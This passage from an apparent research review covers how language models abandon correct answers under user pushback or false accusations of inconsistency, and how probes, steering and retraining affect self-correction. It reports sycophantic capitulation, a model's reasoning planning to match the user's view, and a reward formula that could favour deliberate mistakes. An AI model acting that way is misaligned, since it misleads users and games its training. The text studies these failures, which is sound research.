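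The wording of the challenge also affects how much accuracy falls. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers repeated the same challenge for nine turns. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy dropped from 31.5% to as low as 19.1% with "You are wrong", but only from 31.6% to 26.8% with "Are you sure?"

Reasoning models are usually less likely to abandon a right answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, sent the same eight messages to nine of them, and eight held to their right answers significantly better than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.1 abandoned its right answer at least once on 33 of the 578 questions it had answered correctly (6%). The exception was Claude 4.5, which did so on 347 of 664 (52%), although in about half of those cases it later returned to the right answer and kept it.

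The researchers attribute half of the failures to "self-doubt" or "social conformity". They assigned these labels largely according to which message came before the change, so the labels describe the challenge better than they explain the model's response.

Both of these multiple-choice studies examined only answers that were right at first. Every challenge was therefore unwarranted, and the results can't show whether a model gives way more readily when it is actually wrong. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged right and wrong answers alike, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The rates below follow from their counts:

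| Model | After "Are you sure?": right answers spoiled / wrong answers corrected | After "You are wrong!": right answers spoiled / wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% / 23% | 8% / 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% / 14% | 71% / 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% / 9% | 23% / 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% / 9% | 19% / 14% |

Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its right answers and corrected a fair share of its wrong ones, so when it changes an answer, that is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71% of its right answers when the user said they were wrong. If it apologised after being accused just as bluntly of contradicting itself, the apology would be very weak evidence that it had noticed a contradiction.

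The table leaves out cases where a model gave in by replacing one wrong answer with another. GPT-5.2's result is hard to explain. It changed 54% of its right answers to wrong ones after a mild "Are you sure?", but in the multiple-choice study it gave in on only 13% of questions over eight messages that included "Are you sure?" The mathematics and reasoning questions were harder for it, which may explain part of the difference.

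### Being told that it argued the opposite elsewhere

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, came closer to an accusation of inconsistency. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions and seven models, including GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off:

1. In one session, the researchers instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong option.
2. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. The researchers kept the cases in which it was right.
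3. They showed it the argument for the wrong option and asked again. In one version, the argument was anonymous. In the other, a note said that the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question.

The anonymous argument alone often changed the answer. Qwen3.5-35B changed 17.5% of its right answers and Llama 3.1 8B changed 97.3%. The average across the seven models was 48.7%. The note raised this rate for every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, but barely changed for Gemma 4 26B.

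The argument was identical in both versions, so the note must have caused the increase. Telling a model that it argued otherwise elsewhere can therefore make it more likely to abandon a right answer than the argument alone would. This fits the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which an earlier answer no longer swayed Gemma once the researchers attributed it to another model.

The note was true but misleading, because it omitted that the model had been told to write the argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test a false note, which would credit the model with another model's argument.

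### Conflicts with an outside claim

Models change their answers more readily on some subjects than on others. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model its rating and reasoning alongside an opposing claim. The model had written the opposing claim itself, but the prompt attributed it to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and cited one of four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. Ten samples of each combination gave 1,920 responses per model.

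The model could move towards the opposing claim (persuasion), move away from it (backfire) or stay put (immunity). The researchers measure this as

$$\text{TE} = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \cdot e},$$

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the ratings before and after, *a* and *e* are the levels of source and evidence from 1 to 4, and *d* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means persuasion.

The models' average scores were between 0.02 and 0.26 on clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals sever bonds in human DNA. Every model scored higher on exaggerated or overly absolute claims, with averages from 0.14 to 0.73. The questions about knowing how to ski or sing are more like the exaggerated claims than the false ones, so although the chatbots readily conceded on those questions, they may not do so on facts they reliably get right.

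The scores depend on the strength of the source and evidence as well as on how far a model moved. A one-point shift counts as 1 with the weakest source and evidence, but only 1/16 with the strongest. The paper's appendix also describes some shifts as backfire, although its tables list them as positive, which means persuasion.

This experiment set a model's earlier view against an outside claim, not against another of its own answers. The prompt also did not ask the model whether it had contradicted itself, so a changed rating shows that the model was persuaded, not that it admitted a contradiction.

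### Explanations that correct nothing

A model can also give a convincing account of its mistake without becoming any more reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models transcripts of three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 years old. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the weaker models usually assigned it to an adult. In 603 of the sessions, which took place in July 2026, Lee then revealed who wrote each answer and asked the model to explain its choices.

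| Model | Correct matches, no background given | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model, but it was also by far the most likely to mention stereotyping. In the passages that Lee read, it usually described stereotyping as a fault in its own reasoning. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Across all models, only 4 of 603 explanations put the blame on the text or the task.

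Having more mistakes to explain can't fully account for DeepSeek's total, because GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and mentioned stereotyping only twice. The difference may be mostly in how the two models write about errors. The counts come from a search for word patterns, and the study used only three texts, so they are weak evidence about stereotyping in general.

Lee calls the result "confession without correction", which is easy to misread because the models had no opportunity to correct anything. Lee did not give them a new matching task in the same chat, and a fresh session does not include the earlier explanation. The study therefore shows that a fluent diagnosis does not indicate good judgment, but it does not show that models fail to act on their diagnoses.

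### The false accusation

To tell whether a model detects its contradictions or only admits to them because it is accused, an experimenter also needs to accuse it when it has not contradicted itself. If the model admits to 95% of real contradictions and 90% of invented ones, nearly all of its admissions are responses to being accused. A third group of conversations, in which the user only asks the model to think again, would show how often it changes its answer without being accused.

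None of the studies above includes this control in full:

| Study | What the user says or implies | Tested when true | Tested when false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizumoto and colleagues | You gave the opposite answer in another chat | Yes | No |
| Kundu and Goswami | Your beliefs and your behaviour conflict | Not in the published example | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, and their 2026 follow-up | Your answer may be wrong | No | Yes |
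| Saadat and Nemzer | Your answer may be wrong, or is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | You argued for another option in an earlier session | Yes, but on instruction | No |
| Lee | These are the true authors | Yes | No |

Saadat and Nemzer cover both sides of the comparison, but they study accusations of error, not inconsistency. Wu's choice-blindness experiment used false statements about what a model had said, but they concerned a single choice.

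The control also needs both answers to be visible. If the alleged contradiction is in another chat, even a perfect model can't check the user's claim and can only judge how plausible it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the Salar question were far from consistent, so a report that it had given the opposite answer elsewhere would be quite believable. Its answers to the reversed question hardly ever changed, so the same report would deserve more doubt. A good reply would explain that the model can't see the other chat, acknowledge that the two answers conflict if the report is right, and defend one of them with a reason.

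When both answers are in the same context, the model can check whether they contradict each other. The experimenter could show it a Yes to "Is the Salar south of the river?" and a No to "Is the river south of the Salar?", and say that these contradict each other. The answers use different words but agree, and both are true, so a model that apologises for them is responding to the accusation rather than to a contradiction.

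## What internal measurements and retraining show

A model's text is weak evidence of whether it noticed a contradiction, since a model can apologise without noticing one or not mention one it could have named. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also measure its internal state while it answers, or retrain it and see what changes.

### Probes, steering and patching

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To build a probe for errors, they collect the activations **h** from answers already marked right or wrong, then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

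$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They usually report its AUC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

A high AUC shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property, but not that the model uses that information, because much of what activations contain doesn't affect a given answer. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the label. For example, if most of the wrong answers in the training examples are about obscure people, a probe for errors could work by detecting whether the person is obscure.

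Steering is a test of use. Researchers add a multiple of some direction **v** to the activations,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v},$$

and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. (Tsui did this to make a model process its own text more like a user's.) A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the test needs a control. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes one for yes-or-no questions. The researchers push the model away from its original answer throughout its reasoning, then repeat the test with a random direction at right angles to the first. If both pushes flip equally many answers, the chosen direction has no special role.

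A third method, patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) replaces the activations for an answer with an average, which removes what was specific to that answer. It then restores the original activations at one position and layer and tests whether the model can again tell right answers from wrong ones.

### A lean that is readable before the reasoning

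Arcuschin and colleagues used probes to test whether a model leans towards Yes or No before it starts to argue. They trained the probes to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B answers Yes to a given type of question, such as which of two books is longer. They tested the probes on each of 29 sets of facts after training on the other 28. The best probe, at layer 44, explained about 67% of the variation between question types.

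The probe worked best at a colon in the prompt. In the published prompts, the colon comes just before the question, after a phrase such as "about movies". If that is where the researchers measured, the model had not yet read the names being compared or the word "longer" or "shorter". The probe would then be detecting a lean that goes with the topic, which fits the researchers' observation that some sets of facts lean the same way for both comparisons.

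This supports the idea that something other than the argument influences the answer. It is weaker evidence about individual pairs, because the probe predicts an average for each type of question. The 33% is also the best result across many layers and 11 positions, and the held-out set often had similar questions in the training data, such as other questions about US places. The researchers propose steering along the probe's direction as a next step but did not do it.

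*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies both steps to a different kind of decision, whether a reasoning model will call an external tool. Across two models and two benchmarks, probes predicted the decision with more than 90% accuracy before the model had written any reasoning, and steering could influence it. Probe accuracy fell once the reasoning began, dipping about 5% of the way through. An early leaning can therefore affect the outcome, but the dip makes it less plausible that the decision is fixed and stays equally detectable while the model writes a justification for it.

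### Why models rarely take back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retraction, in which a model states that an answer it has just given is wrong. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B, all from 2024. They left out reasoning models, which retract often but also re-check a great deal. Because models differ in what they know, each one got its own test set:

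1. The researchers asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and recorded the model's answers, for example Hillary Clinton.
2. In separate interactions, they asked the same model where Clinton was born and what her profession is.
3. They kept a wrong answer only if these replies conflicted with the original question, so that the model had the knowledge to reject it. They also included right answers, if the model answered all the follow-up questions correctly.
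4. They put the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

A second set of questions asked for a child of a celebrity's lesser-known parent.

Each wrong answer in these sets contradicts another answer the model gives. For example, the model names Clinton as someone born in New York in one context but gives a different birthplace in another. The two statements appear in the same context only if the model writes the birthplace after the name.

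| Model | Wrong answers retracted, birthplace questions | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53.0% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions. When the three smaller models retracted an answer, that answer was wrong 77% to 99% of the time.

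The rates were low partly because the models stopped writing. Llama 3.1 8B ended its reply straight after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. On the celebrity questions, the added word made almost no difference. The wording of the question also affected the rate. Llama retracted 46% of wrong answers when the question began "Can you name" and 6% when it ended "Just name one."

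To look for an internal cause, the researchers trained probes on 2,400 answers to general-knowledge and science questions, half of them wrong. None of this data involved retraction. On the test sets, the probes' scores were better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. Three measures of the model's uncertainty hardly predicted retraction, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.53.

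Yang and Jia call the property these probes detect the model's "belief". When the models gave wrong answers, their internal state resembled the one that accompanies right answers, even though the same models gave conflicting information when asked separately. Yang and Jia conclude that the models were not concealing errors they had detected internally.

### Changing the internal verdict

Yang and Jia then steered the models at the last token of the answer, using the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers in the general-knowledge data. They also fine-tuned Llama to add "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The figures below, for the birthplace questions, follow from the published precision and recall:

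| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 3% |
| With "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards "right" | 1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |
| Steered according to a separate correctness probe | 74% | 18% |

Steering Llama towards "wrong" made it retract nearly all its answers, including most of the correct ones, so it did not become better at judging them. The result does show that this direction can control retraction, which the probe alone could not show.

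Steering worked in two ways. First, it affected whether the model kept writing. When steered towards "wrong", Llama almost never stopped after the name and often added a birthplace or profession, which gave it something to check the name against. Second, steering changed what information later tokens took from the answer. A model's attention mechanism determines both how much a later token draws on an earlier one and what information it takes from it. With "is" added, patching only the information from the steered model raised retraction of wrong answers from 57% to 98%, as much as full steering did. Patching only how strongly later tokens attended to the answer raised it to 59%.

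Fine-tuning seems to have used the same internal mechanism, since the steering directions from the original model still controlled the fine-tuned one. Steering towards "wrong" made it reject every wrong answer and nearly every right one, while steering towards "right" cut its retraction of wrong answers from 85% to 28%. The original probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better after fine-tuning, so the training probably improved the model's internal judgment of its answers and did not just teach it a phrase.

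Fine-tuning also made the model retract more of its right answers, up from 3% to 24%. Half of the answers in this test were wrong, but if a model with the same retraction rates were right 90% of the time, about 72% of its retractions would be mistaken. The fine-tuning data and the test also used the same type of question, so the result does not show how well the skill would carry over to other subjects.

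In a smaller experiment with school mathematics, the researchers steered Llama near the first error in 188 wrong solutions. Steering towards "wrong" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases, but steering towards "right" also did so in 18%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the solution, regardless of direction.

### Probes that follow the model's own judgement

Yang and Jia trained their probes on labels of right and wrong, but the probes tracked the model's behaviour more closely than they tracked the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this problem directly. A model's judgement of its answer usually agrees with the facts, so a probe could score well by tracking either the judgement or the facts. The two differ only when the model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one, such as 197 for 14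 × 14.

Lu collected these conflicts from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times per question. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer to each question, recorded the activations at the end of each answer, and then asked the model whether it believed that answer was correct. Lu kept only the questions on which the model gave fairly confident verdicts on both answers.

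Lu first computed a direction from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in one subject, without using the model's verdicts, and applied it to conflicts in the other subject. If the direction represented truth, it should have ranked the right answers the model rejected above the wrong answers the model endorsed. In all eight tests, it more often ranked the wrong answers higher, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.87 for that order.

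Lu then used the verdicts to estimate two directions, one for truth and one for the model's judgement. The judgement direction carried over to the other subject in every test, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction's AUCs ranged from 0.17 to 0.44, all below chance. The two labels are opposites on these conflicts, so a supposed truth direction with an AUC of 0.3 for truth has an AUC of 0.7 for the model's judgement.

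The study deliberately sampled only confident disagreements, so it does not show how often an ordinary probe would mislead. It also covers only simple linear directions in fairly small models. Llama 3.1 8B did have a truth direction that worked within a single subject, mathematics.

Still, the warning applies to the last row of the retraction table, where Yang and Jia chose the steering direction with a second probe, trained on Llama's own right and wrong answers. This probe was 82% accurate on the same type of question, but on another subject it might follow the model's judgement rather than the truth. Such a probe could give high scores to both answers in a contradictory pair. The scores might then show that the model treats both as true, but they would not show which one is false.

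### Whether inconsistency leaves its own trace

A statement can be false without being contradictory, so a probe for errors does not specifically detect contradictions. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for a signal of inconsistency in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025. Lee used 17 philosophical cases, each with an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. For example, one statement described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its control described a square drawn inside a circle.

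The model had to label each of the 85 statements coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It chose the expected label for 55% of them and labeled 58 paradoxical, although only 32 were. If the three problem labels are counted as one, it flagged 93% of the problem statements but also 10 of the 17 coherent controls.

Probes on the activations just before the answer were somewhat more accurate than the model's own answers. The best probe averaged 79% accuracy over coherent and problem statements, weighting the two groups equally, compared with 67% for the model's answers. Lee kept all versions of a case together when splitting the data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a reworded example. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements reached at most 54%.

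This suggests that the model has some information about incoherence before it answers but doesn't fully use it. A probe trained to predict the model's upcoming verdict did even better, at 92%, though it had only 12 "coherent" verdicts to learn from. As in Lu's study, the model's own judgement was easier to predict than the correct label.

Lee does not claim to have found a concept of impossibility. The controls were exactly the coherent statements, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between them and the problem statements. Lee also did not steer the model. The impossible statements were mostly single sentences, so it is not yet known whether two conflicting answers in one conversation produce the same signal.

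### Two aims of retraining

Training can make a model contradict itself less often or notice more of its contradictions. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 100 of every 1,000 question pairs and would notice 30 of those contradictions if it saw both answers, leaving 70 unnoticed. Cutting the contradictions to 20 with the same detection rate would leave 14 unnoticed. Raising the detection rate to 90% instead would leave 10 unnoticed, but the model would still produce all 100 contradictions.

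The first kind of success can also make the second harder to achieve, because false alarms weigh more heavily when contradictions are rare.

Yang and Jia's fine-tuning falls under the second aim because they scored whether the model said that its answer was wrong, but they did this only for single answers. None of the training studies described here measured whether a model became better at noticing contradictions between two of its own answers.

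### Why training on corrections can fail

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to improve its answer on a second attempt without being told whether the first was right. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash, which are no longer current. Their method, SCoRe, uses an answer key during training but not afterwards.

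An obvious approach is to fine-tune a model on examples in which it corrected itself. The researchers tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, along with a variant that paired wrong solutions with right ones. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
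| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

A model trained only on successful corrections learned to change answers but not when to change them. Adding examples in which right answers were left unchanged fixed this, but made the model less likely to change any answer. In the most extreme case, no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

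Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift, meaning that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. As training on the wrong–right pairs continued, the model got better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model on its own new attempts, which removes the first problem but not the second, because repeating a right answer receives the same reward as correcting a wrong one.

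SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards a right second attempt while penalising the model for changing how it writes its first attempts. This separates the two attempts, so that the second does not simply copy the first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ equal to 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1),$$

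leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. If α is 2, two right attempts earn 2 points, a successful correction earns 3, and spoiling a right answer costs 1.

On its own, this formula gives the highest score to a wrong answer followed by a right one, so it could reward a model for making a mistake on purpose. The results show little sign of that. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics. On a programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro, it fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

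Only part of the improvement over the untrained model comes from self-correction itself. A model given ordinary training for a single attempt reached 61.8% accuracy in mathematics, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt, which also takes more computation. But with a budget of 32 solutions per problem, correcting half of them before taking a vote raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for a vote over 32 separate solutions.

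SCoRe made the model better at correcting single answers, but the researchers scored only the answers, so they didn't measure whether the model detected its mistakes. In one example, the model first gives the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1. On its second attempt it reduces the numbers earlier and correctly gets 3, but the new solution doesn't mention the mistake.

### Training for agreement

Training for consistency mostly serves the first aim. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now also retired, reason through neutral questions. They then added a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was right and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway. The method does not require known correct answers. They also trained a control model on neutral questions with its own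 answers to them.

The table gives the extra share of cases in which something pushed the model to a wrong answer. For "Are you sure?" and swapped order, it gives the share in which the model changed its answer.

| What pushed the model | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suggestion (the trained case) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
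| A wrong answer in its own turn, which it had to explain | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| An argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two options in swapped order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training carried over well to some new kinds of pressure. It helped less with explaining a wrong answer, which is close to post-hoc rationalization. It did no better than the control when the order was swapped, which is the closest case to a reversed question. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because a swap adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

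Reversed questions pose another difficulty. Because they call for opposite words, training a model simply to repeat itself would create contradictions.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) considers such logical relations in models that decide whether a scenario satisfies a set of rules. The researchers first ask the original model about each rule in a separate call, twice per rule. They then use reinforcement learning to reward a verdict on the whole set that agrees with those answers. The answers stay fixed during training, so if they are wrong, the reward favours a verdict that agrees with the mistake. Supervised fine-tuning had not worked well, because consistent examples were expensive to collect and the models generalized poorly to new scenarios.

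*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rule it states correctly predicts its behaviour, and training can change either the rule or the behaviour. If the model states that it refuses a certain request but complies, training can make it refuse or make it state a looser rule. Both changes remove the contradiction, and the consistency reward does not determine which is better.

### Reasoning that gives the contradiction away

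Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed question. They did not reward identical answers. They mainly trained gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025.

In one setting, the original question included a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question left it out. One question asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered No and described the act as minor. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not the opinion's influence on the answer. After training, the model still answered No, but its reasoning concluded that the act was unacceptable and included a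 plan to adjust the response to match the user's view.

Without the cue, the model answers Yes, so the two versions still contradict each other. But someone who reads the reasoning can now predict the contradiction. The training served neither aim directly, though it made the cause of a conflict visible, which could help a person or another model spot the conflict.

On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator went from catching 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer to catching 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. The combined score for catching these cases and avoiding false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets.

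In the other setting, a language model wrote the changed questions. Some inverted the original, for example by replacing "most" with "least", which makes this setting closer to asking reversed questions. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The reasoning itself became more informative on two of the four datasets, while the improvement on the other two came from more consistent answers, which serves the first aim. Training in one setting did not carry over to the other.

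The method also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. Hase and Potts point out that cues against an option rely on negation, which language models have long handled badly. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* found that newer models still have this weakness. GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50% of question families with nested negations, compared with 84% for conditional fallacies and 86% for propositional logic. The researchers do not settle whether consistency training could close that gap without lowering accuracy.
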